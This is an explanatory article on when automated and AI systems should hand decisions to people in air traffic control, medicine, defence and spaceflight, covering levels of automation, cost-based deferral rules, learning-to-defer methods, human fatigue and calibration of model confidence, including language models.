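# Handing decisions from AI to people in air traffic control, medicine, strategic defence and crewed spaceflight

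## What does it mean for a machine to hand a decision to a person?

A handoff is the passing of a decision, or of control, from an automated system to a person. Automation is much older than artificial intelligence. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) design standard, defines it as a device or system doing independently what a human formerly did. Designers usually leave some cases to people, either because the machine handles them badly or because law or custom requires a person to be responsible for the result. Handoffs matter most where a wrong decision can kill, and four such fields already rely on automation: air traffic control, medicine, strategic defence (missile warning, air and missile defence, and the command of nuclear weapons) and crewed spaceflight.

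In air traffic control, long-established software warns controllers when the projected paths of two aircraft come too close. Since September 2026, an FAA tool named SMART has also recommended routes and departure times that reduce delays. Controllers keep the aircraft apart themselves. In medicine, software marks suspicious areas on mammograms and photographs of skin, and early-warning systems in intensive care monitor patients' readings and raise alerts. A doctor usually makes the diagnosis and chooses the treatment.

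In strategic defence, computers turn satellite and radar readings into warnings of missile launches, and some air-defence systems can fire at an incoming missile without an order. United States policy requires that autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In crewed spaceflight, capsules such as SpaceX's Crew Dragon dock with the International Space Station automatically, and escape systems can pull a crew away from a failing rocket without a command. Astronauts and flight controllers watch the approach to the station and can stop it or steer by hand.

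### Three kinds of handoff

Three events are called handoff. In one, the machine passes a case to a person because its estimated chance of being right is low. Computer scientists call this abstention, and Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues survey 100 papers on ways to build it in *Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems*. They describe the mechanism as a function g that takes the data x of a case and returns 0 if the machine should answer or 1 if a person should. When g should return 1 depends on how harmful each party's mistakes are and on the burden of asking a person.

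Their running example is a dermatologist who checks images for melanoma, a skin cancer. Under plain human oversight, the model gives an answer on every image and the dermatologist accepts or rejects each answer. Under abstention, she receives only the images that g sends her and judges them herself, often using knowledge the model lacks, such as the patient's history. This saves her a lot of time, but no doctor looks at the rest of the images.

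A handoff can also happen because the machine fails. An autopilot that disconnects when its airspeed sensors disagree does so because it has lost data it needs to work, not because it has assessed whether the pilot would fly better. The pilot then has to take control. Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist whose paper on the "ironies of automation" started much of the research on this subject, wrote about process plants and flight decks where designers expect an operator to take over in abnormal conditions. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* (2023) draws on her work to explain that this goes badly because the operator has been attending to something else and has to work out what is happening before acting.

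One proposed remedy is to inform people before the machine reaches its limit. *Autonomy Degradation Workspace* describes a design concept for air traffic management in which the software identifies a coming need for help, then decides whether, when and how to present the information. The person responds, and the automation carries out the solution. The timing adapts to the situation, but the amount of detail stays constant so that people know what to expect. The paper argues that this should make sudden, stressful handovers rarer.

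Finally, a person may take over without being asked, having decided that the machine is wrong even though it has raised no alarm. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, give the example of a clinician who oversees an early-warning system in intensive care and acts on a patient whose pattern the system has missed. This works only if the clinician notices the pattern herself. Baum and Laux add that after long use of such a system, her own sense of which patients are in danger may come partly from its predictions, which would make her judgement a weaker check on it.

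### From giving advice to acting alone

How much a machine can hand over to a person depends on how much of the task it does. An influential model by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000), divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can be highly automated at one stage and hardly at all at another. SMART, for example, does most of the gathering and analysis but only suggests actions. According to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*, it combines 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, and forecasts demand for airspace hours, days or weeks ahead.

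Parasuraman and his co-authors used a ten-level scale for the choice of an action. The right-hand column below adds the person's position.

| Level | What the computer does | Position of the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Decides and acts alone |
| 2 to 4 | Offers every option (2), a short list (3) or a single suggestion (4) | In the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion once the person approves | In the loop |
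| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a limited time | On the loop |
| 7 to 9 | Acts, then informs the person always (7), on request (8) or only when its own program calls for it (9) | Can correct only afterwards |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person | Out of the loop |

A human is *in the loop* when the machine cannot act until a person approves, and *on the loop* when the machine acts unless a person stops it. Baum and Laux argue that moving from approval at level 5 to a veto at level 6 changes the person's role in kind, although the scale makes it look like one more small step. They test which role a person has by imagining that person absent. If the process then produces nothing, the person was in the loop; if it produces its output anyway, the person was at most on the loop. If the operator falls asleep, the decision is delayed at level 5, but the machine's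 choice goes through at level 6.

These labels apply to particular decisions, so more than one can apply to the same machine. Baum and Laux describe a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change (in the loop), picks its own route unless the driver overrides it (on the loop) and, in an emergency, brakes too quickly for anyone to intervene. People can influence the braking only by adjusting its sensitivity in advance. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), on AI in critical infrastructure, likewise ties "in the loop" to decisions that have a high impact or affect safety.

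In practice, people use "human in the loop" more loosely than this. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase to separate traditions: in aviation the person prevents harm, in the debate on autonomous weapons the person authorises an action, and in machine learning the person's responses are used for further training. Someone who labels images for a training set is in the loop in the machine-learning sense, but has no power to stop anything.

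Requiring a person to approve a machine's recommendations does not guarantee that the person checks them carefully. The chief executive of Air Space Intelligence, the company that built SMART, told KUNR that "the machine never makes a decision" (*Do AI and air traffic control mix?*, 2026). By the test above he is right about who decides, because a round-the-clock operations centre reviews each recommendation and local facilities can reject it (Davis, *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*). The quality of that review matters more now that SMART covers all 22 of the centres that handle en route traffic in the United States, despite earlier concerns in Congress about testing and oversight (Ryan, *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, 2026). How often reviewers reject a recommendation, and whether they are right to, would be better evidence of that quality than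 the requirement that they approve it.

Baum and Laux argue that a person can be in the loop without overseeing anything, for example by clicking "approve" on every case without judging any. They think a well-prepared supervisor on the loop may protect people better. Their argument rests on definitions, and they do not compare the two arrangements empirically. It is consistent with the European Union's AI Act, which requires effective oversight of high-risk systems and, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, expects overseers to be able to interpret, override and reverse a system's output.

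Practice seems to be moving towards fewer points at which a person must approve a decision. Almost all the specialists interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) called in-the-loop the present norm, and many expected a move to on-the-loop as confidence grows. For one defence surveillance system, national law blocks that move by making a human responsible for lethal decisions.

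### Written rules and learned models

Rule-based software follows conditions that an engineer wrote down. For instance, a conflict warning in air traffic control sounds if the projected paths of two aircraft bring them within a set distance of each other in a set time. When such software errs, an investigator can usually find the condition responsible.

Machine learning puts examples in place of the written condition. Developers collect n cases x₁ to xₙ with their correct answers y₁ to yₙ, and a training program searches a large family of functions for the one, f, that makes the average error smallest:

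R(f) = (1/n) × Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here L is the loss, a number that grows with the error on a single case, and the sum runs over all n cases. For melanoma, each xᵢ is an image and each yᵢ records whether the patient had the disease. Davis notes that SMART also uses machine learning, but to predict traffic rather than generate text.

Punzi and colleagues state that the formula assumes all the examples come independently from the same distribution. A low average error is therefore weak evidence of how a system will perform on cases from a different one. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases a system handles in use and those on which its makers built or trained it. It occurs, for example, when a melanoma model trained on images from a hospital's own camera starts receiving photographs from patients' phones. It can also occur when the kind of input stays the same but the frequency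 of the answers changes, as when a model from a specialist clinic moves to mass screening, where melanoma is far rarer. Punzi and colleagues point out that a shift, unlike a single odd case, causes consistent and predictable failures. People can therefore monitor for it, but the same mistake can also reach many patients before anyone notices.

Many learned models attach a confidence to each answer, and whether they abstain depends on that number. A model is *well calibrated* when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 moles that such a model calls harmless with 90 per cent confidence, about 90 are harmless. A model is *overconfident* when its stated confidence is higher than how often it is right, as when only 70 of the 100 moles are harmless. An overconfident model will decide cases that it should pass to a person, so that person has no chance to correct its mistakes.

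Many of the best-documented accidents with automation involve rule-based software. They are still relevant to learned systems because the person's part in the handoff has changed much less than the machine's. A pilot who has stopped following the flight will struggle to take over, whatever kind of program has been flying. *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities* (2025) finds that the problems Bainbridge described in earlier automation recur with AI design tools, including people losing track of the situation and having to manage the automation on top of the hard part of the job. The analogy with older automation gives good reason to expect the same problems in learned systems, but not to assume that they will be equally common.

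The comparison is weaker on the machine's side. The autopilot disconnects because an engineer foresaw that sensors might disagree and wrote a condition for it. A melanoma classifier with no such safeguard will return an answer for a photograph of a carpet, perhaps with high confidence. An investigator cannot look up the faulty condition afterwards, because the classifier's behaviour comes from many numerical settings that training adjusted together. *Transitioning to human interaction with AI systems* (2021) adds that AI systems keep changing as they learn in new surroundings, which would make last year's test results a poor guide. That applies to systems that keep learning in service. A model whose settings are frozen before release behaves the same way until its next update, even if its surroundings change.

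### How deference goes wrong

*Reliable deference* means that a system hands over the cases a person would decide better, early enough and clearly enough for that person to act. Either the machine or the person can cause it to fail. A *missed handoff* is a case that the machine decided itself and got wrong, but that a person would have got right. A person who does see the case may still accept the machine's wrong answer. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence shows that it is wrong. For example, a pharmacist might dispense the dose on her screen although the chart in her hand rules it out. Experiments have found this bias in clinicians and other groups.

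The two failures can occur together. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) concerns models that leave out a hazard they would otherwise report, because their instructions assign them a narrower task. For example, a program told to measure a lung nodule might not mention a broken rib on the same scan. The paper argues that the person who trusts the program is then the least likely to look for what it left out.

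A machine that handed over every case would never miss a handoff, but it would also make *needless handoffs*, passing a person cases that it would have decided at least as well. Each one takes up attention, and a doctor who gets 200 such cases in a morning has less attention for the one that needs her judgment. People can also trust a machine too little and introduce an error by overruling it when it is right. Punzi and colleagues list this "algorithmic aversion", along with over-reliance, among the problems that hybrid systems should solve.

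All of this assumes that someone is there to receive the case and has time to think. When that is doubtful, much depends on whether the system has a *safe default*, a state it can enter without anyone deciding and that harms no one for some time. A capsule has one during the early part of its approach to a space station, provided its path would take it safely past the station if its engines stopped. An airliner in flight has nothing as good, because it can circle while people work out what to do, but only until its fuel runs out.

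## When should a machine hand over?

A machine should hand a case to a person when doing so avoids more harm than it causes. Suppose the machine has a chance p of deciding the case wrongly, and the person who would receive it has a chance h. Let L now stand for the harm a wrong decision does, and d for the cost of the handoff itself, which includes the delay and the person's time. If the machine keeps the case, the expected harm is pL. If the person decides, the expected harm is hL, and the handoff adds d. Handing over is therefore better when

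pL > hL + d

Subtracting hL from both sides and dividing by L gives

p − h > d/L

The left side is the machine's chance of error on this case minus the person's. The right side is how bad a handoff is relative to an error. If 200 handoffs are as bad as one error, d/L is 0.5 per cent, and the machine should hand over any case on which its chance of error exceeds the person's by more than half a percentage point.

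Higher stakes make handoffs easier to justify, because d/L shrinks as L grows. But d/L never falls below zero, so a handoff still requires p to be larger than h. Even when lives are at stake, a machine should not defer to a person who is more likely to get the decision wrong, because that increases the expected harm.

In an emergency, the delay can also do as much harm as a wrong decision. The expected loss from handing over is then d = w + qL, where w is the cost of the person's time and q is the chance that the harm, L, occurs while the machine waits for an answer. Dividing by L gives d/L = w/L + q. As the stakes rise, w/L shrinks towards zero but q does not change. Suppose a rocket's escape system would decide wrongly in 10 per cent of emergencies. The crew would decide wrongly in only 1 per cent, but their answer would come too late in 15 per cent (q = 0.15). Their advantage of 9 percentage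 points is smaller than q, so the system should act alone, however many people are on board. If there were a safe default, q would be close to zero for as long as the default held, and the same crew should decide.

The formula assumes that all errors do equal harm. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general version, in which the machine hands over when the expected loss from its own answer exceeds that from the expert's by at least c, the cost of asking. Suppose that missing a melanoma is 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. A program that errs on 3 per cent of moles, always by recommending an unnecessary biopsy, then does less harm than a dermatologist who errs on 1 per cent, always by missing a melanoma.

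People also have limited time. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) represents this as a cap, β, on the share of cases the machine may hand over. If errors do equal harm and a radiologist can read 50 of the day's 1,000 scans, the best 50 to send are those where the machine's chance of error, p, exceeds the radiologist's, h, by the most. The scans the machine is least sure about may not be the best ones to send, since some may be just as hard for the radiologist.

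### Chow's reject rule

The idea of a machine that declines to answer is almost as old as machine pattern recognition. For machines that read characters, Chow (1957) assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and used decision theory to find the best system under those weights. His later paper *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) relates the share of cases a machine rejects to the share it gets wrong.

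Dalitz, in *kNN Confidence and Rejection*, writes Chow's rule as a condition on the probabilities of the possible answers: reject the case x if

P(ωᵢ | x) < 1 − t for every class ωᵢ

Here t is the largest chance of error the designer will accept. The machine rejects a case if even the most probable answer has a chance of error above t. This is the cost rule, simplified by assuming that the person has the same chance of error, h, on every case. The condition p − h > d/L then becomes p > h + d/L, so t is h + d/L. If the person errs on 1 per cent of cases and d/L is 0.5 per cent, the machine should reject any case where its own chance of error is above 1.5 per cent.

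A lower threshold, t, means fewer errors and more rejections. Chow found that the error rate can be calculated directly from the rejection rates at different thresholds, because a case exactly at the threshold has a chance t of being wrong. When t is 1.5 per cent, rejecting another 100 such cases removes about 1.5 errors.

Dalitz notes that Chow assumed all these probabilities were known. A real machine has to estimate them, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class, which did better on remote-sensing images.

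Chow's rule also ignores who receives the rejected case. Suppose that t is 5 per cent and d/L is 0.5 per cent. On a blurred scan, the machine has a 10 per cent chance of error and the radiologist 12 per cent. On a clear scan, the machine has a 4 per cent chance and the radiologist 1 per cent. Under Chow's rule, the radiologist gets the blurred scan and the machine keeps the clear one. The cost rule correctly does the opposite, because the radiologist is more likely than the machine to misread the blurred scan and less likely to misread the clear one.

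### Learning who is better at what

To use the cost rule, a machine must estimate the person's chance of error as well as its own. *Learning to defer* is a family of methods that estimate both from data. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, credit the name to Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, who proposed the framework in 2018. Each training example has an input x and a correct answer y, as before, plus a person's answer m, such as a dermatologist's opinion of a mole.

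The system consists of a model f and a deferral rule g, which as before is 0 when f should answer and 1 when the person should. Training aims to make the errors of the whole team as rare as possible:

E(f, g) = average of (1 − g(x)) × [f(x) ≠ y] + g(x) × [m ≠ y]

Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. If g assigns 800 of 1,000 images to f, which misclassifies 16, and the dermatologist misclassifies 10 of the other 200, the team's error rate is 26 in 1,000, or 2.6 per cent.

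Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that in the best pairing of model and deferral rule, the model gives the most probable answer and the rule defers when the person is at least as likely to be right as that answer is. This is the cost rule with d set to zero. Their framework also allows a penalty c(x) for consulting the person on case x, which brings back the threshold.

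Mozannar and Sontag show that a model can work better with a person if it is trained together with the rule for deferring to them. The alternative is to train the model as usual, train another to predict when the person will be right, and compare the two confidences. In their example, the cases fall into two groups and the person is perfect on the larger one. A simple model trained to fit both groups may fit neither. Joint training can leave the larger group to the person and fit the model to the smaller one, where the team needs it. In 200 simulated trials with simple linear models, joint training beat the comparison of confidences by 6.39 percentage points on average.

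Joint training helped less with a large neural network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. In place of a person, the test used a program that was always right on some classes and guessed on the rest. The average gain was about 1 percentage point, though with only 2,000 training images joint training reached 70.12 per cent, compared with 62.33 per cent without it.

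### "Defer" as an extra answer

Training programs cannot easily minimise a count of errors. A small adjustment to a model usually leaves all its answers unchanged, so the count doesn't show whether the adjustment helped. Researchers therefore minimise a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss.

Mozannar and Sontag built theirs by treating "defer" as one more possible answer. For K diagnoses the network produces K + 1 scores, s₁ to s_K and s_D, where D stands for "defer". A standard formula turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1:

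q_k = exp(s_k) / Σ exp(s_j)

The loss on one case is then

−log q_y − [m = y] × log q_D

The first term falls as the share given to the correct diagnosis rises. The second appears only if the person was right on that case, and it falls as the share given to "defer" rises. In use, the system picks the option with the highest score.

Suppose a mole has an 80 per cent chance of being harmless and a 20 per cent chance of being melanoma, and the dermatologist is right on 90 per cent of moles that look like it. With ideal training, the shares for "harmless", "melanoma" and "defer" are proportional to 0.8, 0.2 and 0.9, so dividing by their sum gives 0.42, 0.11 and 0.47. "Defer" rightly has the largest share, because the dermatologist is more likely to be correct than a diagnosis of "harmless". Mozannar and Sontag prove that minimising their loss always leads to the best rule, a property called consistency.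 The proof assumes a search over all possible functions, but a real network can represent only some of them and sees a limited number of examples.

Another test, closer to real human behaviour, used CIFAR-10H, a set of labels that crowdworkers gave to the CIFAR-10 test images. The simulated person drew each answer from the crowdworkers' answers for that image and was right 95.22 per cent of the time. The team was right 96.29 per cent of the time with the joint method and 95.09 per cent with the simpler method of comparing confidences. But the joint method handed over 48 per cent of the images, and the simpler method only 21 per cent. The joint method therefore gained 1.2 points of accuracy with about 28 extra handoffs per 100 images, so it is the better choice only if a handoff is less than about 4 per cent as bad as an error.

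### Two repairs

When handing over has no downside, the decision depends only on whether the person or the model is more likely to be right. When it has a downside, the decision also depends on how much more likely, so the probabilities must be accurate. Verma and Nalisnick found that Mozannar and Sontag's method often produces inaccurate ones. The method estimates the person's chance of being right from the shares as q_D / (1 − q_D). For the mole above, this gives 0.47 / 0.53, or about 0.9, which is correct. If q_D is above one half, the result is greater than 1, which is impossible for a probability. Ideal training would never produce such a share, but real training did so on 39.4 per cent of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

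Verma and Nalisnick rounded probabilities above 1 down to 1, then measured the average gap between the stated probability that the simulated person would be right and how often that person was right. The gap was 7.58 percentage points, mostly from overestimating the person's accuracy, which would probably cause needless handoffs.

Their repair splits the network's task into K + 1 separate yes-or-no questions, one of which is whether the person will be right. Each score s becomes a probability through 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), which always lies between 0 and 1. The gap fell to 3.01 points, with no loss of accuracy. The method also estimated the expert's errors much better on HAM10000, a collection of 10,015 skin images in seven diagnostic categories. The expert in that test was another neural network, 74 per cent accurate, which also received details such as the patient's age.

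Mozannar and colleagues found a different weakness. They constructed data on which a simple linear model and a simple linear deferral rule could together make no errors at all, and both of the earlier losses failed to find them. Mozannar and Sontag's loss penalises the model for a poor answer even on a case that the system will hand over, so the model keeps working on cases it could leave to the person. The new loss puts both terms inside one logarithm:

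−2 log(q_y + [m = y] × q_D)

The system can lower this loss by answering correctly. Deferring also lowers it, but only if the person was right, in which case neither choice carries a penalty. The paper also proves that finding a good linear pair is computationally hard in general, even when a perfect one exists. Training is therefore not guaranteed to minimise the new loss, although it came close in the experiments with perfect pairs.

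The table gives team accuracy, in per cent, from their benchmark. "Comparing confidences" is the simpler method described above, and "model's confidence only" leaves out the person, as Chow's rule does.

| Test | Mozannar and colleagues | Mozannar and Sontag | Verma and Nalisnick | Comparing confidences | Model's confidence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data with a perfect solution | 97.9 | 89.1 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 88.2 |
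| CIFAR-10H photographs | 96.9 | 96.0 | 96.3 | 96.8 | 96.6 |
| Hate speech | 92.4 | 91.3 | 91.9 | 92.1 | 92.6 |
| Very noisy photographs | 75.5 | 70.7 | 73.2 | 74.3 | 75.6 |
| Collapsed lung on X-ray | 97.6 | 96.3 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 97.2 |
| Airspace opacity on X-ray | 91.3 | 90.8 | 90.6 | 90.5 | 89.9 |

The new loss does much better on the artificial data, but on the real tasks it beats the best simple method by less than 1 point or not at all. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the noisy photographs come from a set of only about 1,200 images, a fifth of which were used for testing. Mozannar and colleagues themselves advise developers to try comparing confidences first. These results suggest that the training loss is not currently the main limit on deferral.

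Recent theory has mostly extended the guarantees and covered more experts. Mozannar and colleagues could not establish whether their loss is also consistent in Mozannar and Sontag's sense. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) report that work in 2024 settled the question with a wider family of losses that have both properties. They extend such guarantees to systems with several experts.

With several experts, the best rule is to hand a case to the expert most likely to be right on it, if that expert is more likely to be right than the model. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, show that treating each expert as an extra answer distorts training. If six of eight experts are right on a case, Mozannar and Sontag's loss gives it seven times the usual weight. Such cases tend to be easy, so training concentrates on them and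 neglects those where the choice of expert matters. A later method rewards only one correct expert per case, but it lowers the scores of the others who were right, so the system can stop choosing a specialist in a rare condition. Montreuil and colleagues instead give the model and each expert separate outputs. In their tests, only this method both stayed stable as experts were added and beat the model alone on every real data set.

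Soen and colleagues consider a model that is impractical to retrain, so that only the deferral rule can be learned. For each case, their method assigns one weight to the model and another to the expert, with a higher weight for a lower expected loss. The system hands over the case when the ratio of the model's weight to the expert's falls below a threshold. In one version, the weight is proportional to exp(−loss/γ), where γ is a constant. The ratio then depends only on the difference between the two losses, which gives the cost rule again. An operator can change how often the system defers by moving the threshold, without retraining the system. That would be useful wherever d varies, for example between a quiet night and a busy morning.

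### When the person gets tired

Most of these methods assume that a person's reliability on a given kind of case never changes. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, collect evidence that it can change. In a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.74 per cent in the early morning to 71.70 per cent in the late morning. In the cost rule, the person's error rate, h, then depends on the time. If it rises from 1 to 3 per cent during a shift and d/L is 0.5 per cent, the machine's threshold should rise from 1.5 to 3.5 per cent.

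Mou and colleagues built two versions of a system that makes this adjustment. The simpler one learns a separate deferral score for each position in a work session. The other uses a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from earlier cases. Its inputs are the current case and whether the person was right on the last case handed over. The researchers compared both versions with a standard system that ignores time.

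On CIFAR-10, the simulated people followed the accuracy curves of three real annotators from CIFAR-10H. For the annotator who tired most, team accuracy rose from 90.38 per cent with the standard system to 93.70 per cent with the recurrent network. For the other two, it rose by 2.15 and 0.92 points. Mou and colleagues then replayed the 200 answers each annotator had given and found similar gains (3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points), though the smallest was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

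Mou and colleagues also tested the system on chest X-rays from CheXpert, a large collection, with a simulated radiologist who tired over each working day and recovered less towards the end of the week. With the recurrent network, the chance that the team scored a randomly chosen image with a finding higher than one without it rose from 0.792 to 0.836. On hate speech, with invented patterns of fatigue and practice, accuracy rose by 0.88 to 1.35 points. The X-ray result probably overstates the benefit in an ordinary hospital, because they took the shape of the decline from a study of radiologists' fatigue and then exaggerated it to make the differences between methods clearer.

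Most of the benefit came from knowing the usual pattern of a session. Without any feedback on whether the person had been right, the recurrent network scored at most 0.36 points lower on CIFAR-10. Such feedback mattered more when the person departed from the usual pattern, but the system gets it only for cases it hands over. If it stops handing cases to a tired person, it cannot detect that she has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest handing over an occasional case to check for recovery. They also warn that a system that takes over as people tire reduces human oversight when the model may be wrong, and they want experts to be able to override it.

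### How far this is from use

None of these experiments tested a deferral system with people making real decisions. They used programs, recorded answers or second neural networks in place of people. Mou and colleagues state that their method needs validation with real clinicians before any high-stakes use. CoDoC, a deferral system for medical images, learned from clinicians' recorded readings, which cannot show how a clinician behaves when a machine has just handed over a case. The clinician may be interrupted, or may assume that the case is hard because the machine handed it over. In the cost rule, h is the clinician's chance of error under those conditions.

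The benchmarks also simplify the decision. They mostly treat every error as equally harmful and attach no penalty to a handoff, and they set no time limit for the person. They use photographs, X-rays, skin images, tweets and similar data, but nothing from air traffic control, missile warning or spaceflight. Learning to defer requires many cases with both the correct answer and a person's answer, which Mozannar and colleagues call expensive to collect even for ordinary tasks. For missile attacks, such data can come only from exercises and simulations.

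Deferral can also make a team less fair than either of its members. Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often tweets in African-American English were wrongly flagged as hateful or offensive than other tweets. The difference was 0.226 for the model alone and 0.03 for a simulated person, but 0.449 when the system chose between them by comparing their confidence. A safety test of a deferral system therefore has to test the model and the person together, because each can perform better alone.

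Montreuil (2026) adds in *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer* that present methods lack reliability guarantees and perform worse under distribution shift. Shift matters to the cost rule because it can make the machine's estimate of p too low.

### What a wrong estimate costs

In the earlier example, the person errs on 1 per cent of cases, d/L is 0.5 per cent and the threshold is 1.5 per cent. Suppose the machine meets 200 cases of an unfamiliar kind and estimates its chance of error on each at 0.2 per cent. That is below the threshold, so it keeps them all and should expect less than one error in total. If its real chance of error on these cases is 20 per cent, it makes 40 errors. If it had handed them over, the person would have made 2 errors, and the delay and work would have been equivalent to 1 more (200 × 0.5 per cent). The machine's overconfidence has therefore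 done as much harm as 37 extra errors.

The opposite mistake does much less harm here. If the machine puts its chance of error at 20 per cent when it is really 0.2 per cent, it hands over all 200 cases. This does harm equivalent to 3 errors, compared with 0.4 if it had kept them. A needless handoff adds at most h + d/L per case, which is 1.5 per cent of the harm of an error in this example, while a missed handoff can add almost the full harm of an error. This favours caution when handing over does little harm and people are reliable. It does not apply to the rocket crew above, because each needless handoff there brings a 15 per cent chance of acting too late.

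An average would hide the problem. Suppose the 200 cases are among 10,000 to which the machine assigns a 0.2 per cent chance of error, and that this estimate is correct for the other 9,800. Those 9,800 produce about 20 errors, which brings the total to about 60, or 0.6 per cent. That is three times the machine's estimate but still well below the threshold of 1.5 per cent, so an inspector who saw only the average would conclude that the machine was right to keep every case.

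## Why do machines stay confident when they are wrong?

A machine learns to estimate its chance of error from the same examples it uses to learn to answer. When a case is unlike any of those examples, the answer is more likely to be wrong, and the error estimate is also unreliable. The estimate can be far too low, so the machine may keep a decision it should hand to a person.

### Measuring calibration

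The most common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, define it by sorting n answers into bins according to their stated confidence:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |p_b − y_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, p_b is their average stated confidence and y_b is the share that were right. The table applies the formula to an imaginary melanoma classifier that has labelled 1,000 images.

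| Stated confidence | Images | Share right | Gap (points) | Contribution to ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 60% | 0 | 0.2 × 0 = 0 |
| 80% | 300 | 75% | 5 | 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 |
| 98% | 500 | 88% | 10 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
| All | 1,000 | | | 6.5 |

The harm comes from the last bin. If the classifier hands a person every image with an estimated chance of error above 5 per cent, it still classifies the 500 images in this bin itself, and it makes 60 errors on them instead of the 10 its estimates imply.

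ffrench-Constant and colleagues note that the result depends on how many bins the evaluator chooses. A low ECE also doesn't show that a model's confidence scores distinguish its mistakes from its correct answers. A classifier that is right on 80 per cent of images and reports 80 per cent confidence for every image has an ECE of zero, but its confidence scores can't help decide which images to hand over.

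The Brier score avoids both problems. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is a, the expected score is

a(1 − p)² + (1 − a)p² = (p − a)² + a(1 − a)

This is lowest when p equals a, so a model gets the best score by stating its true chance of being right. The second term is smallest when a is close to 0 or 1, which rewards a model for separating its good answers from its bad ones.

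### Where overconfidence comes from

The usual loss on a training example is −log q_y, where q_y is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. The loss is 0.105 when q_y is 0.9 and 0.010 when q_y is 0.99, so training can keep lowering the loss after every answer is right by making the scores more extreme. Confident wrong answers would limit this, because the loss is 6.9 when the correct answer gets a probability of only 0.001. But a large network can learn to get nearly all its training examples right. On new cases it makes more errors, and its scores are just as extreme. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) cites a 2017 finding by Guo and colleagues that modern neural networks could be sharply overconfident.

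Unfamiliar inputs are another cause of false confidence. A classifier for seven skin conditions divides 100 per cent among those seven, whatever the photograph shows, because it has no "none of these" option. It can also extend a trend far beyond its training data. Suppose a simple classifier scores how dark and irregular a spot is as a number z, and calculates the chance of melanoma as 1 / (1 + exp(−2z)). The moles in its training set had z between −2 and 2. A mole with z = 1 gets an 88 per cent chance of melanoma. An ink stain with z = 5 gets 99.995 per cent, more than any real melanoma in the training set, although that set contained no ink stains. Larger networks combine many such measures and can go wrong in the same way.

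### What language models state about their confidence

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will give a percentage if a user asks how sure they are. They generate that percentage as text, like the rest of the answer, and nothing in their design forces it to match how often they are right.

Some kinds of training can worsen the match between confidence and accuracy. In reinforcement learning, developers reward certain answers and adjust the model to produce more like them. If a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a guess can only help. *Position* (2026), a paper on self-consistency in language models, cites two studies in which calibration got worse after reinforcement learning. A reward based on the Brier score would remove this incentive, because overstating its confidence would lower the model's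 expected reward.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, a preregistered study by Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), found that language models remain overconfident on average. They were most overconfident on difficult tests and underconfident on easy ones. If a model's confidence determines when it defers to a person, this pattern leads to missed handoffs on hard cases and needless ones on easy cases.

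ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some required exact arithmetic or reasoning about moving objects. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model answered every question three times and gave a probability that it was right. A volunteer with internet access answered the same questions, with one minute for each. Random guessing with an honest 25 per cent confidence would score 0.1875 on the Brier measure, where lower is better.

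| Model | Right answers (%) | ECE (points) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3 | 12.4 | 0.191 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5 | 14.1 | 0.149 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 6.9 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4 | 19.8 | 0.213 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7 | 8.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6 | 18.8 | 0.227 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3 | 34.4 | 0.367 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6 | 6.7 | 0.117 |
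| Human volunteer | 70.5 | 5.3 | 0.105 |

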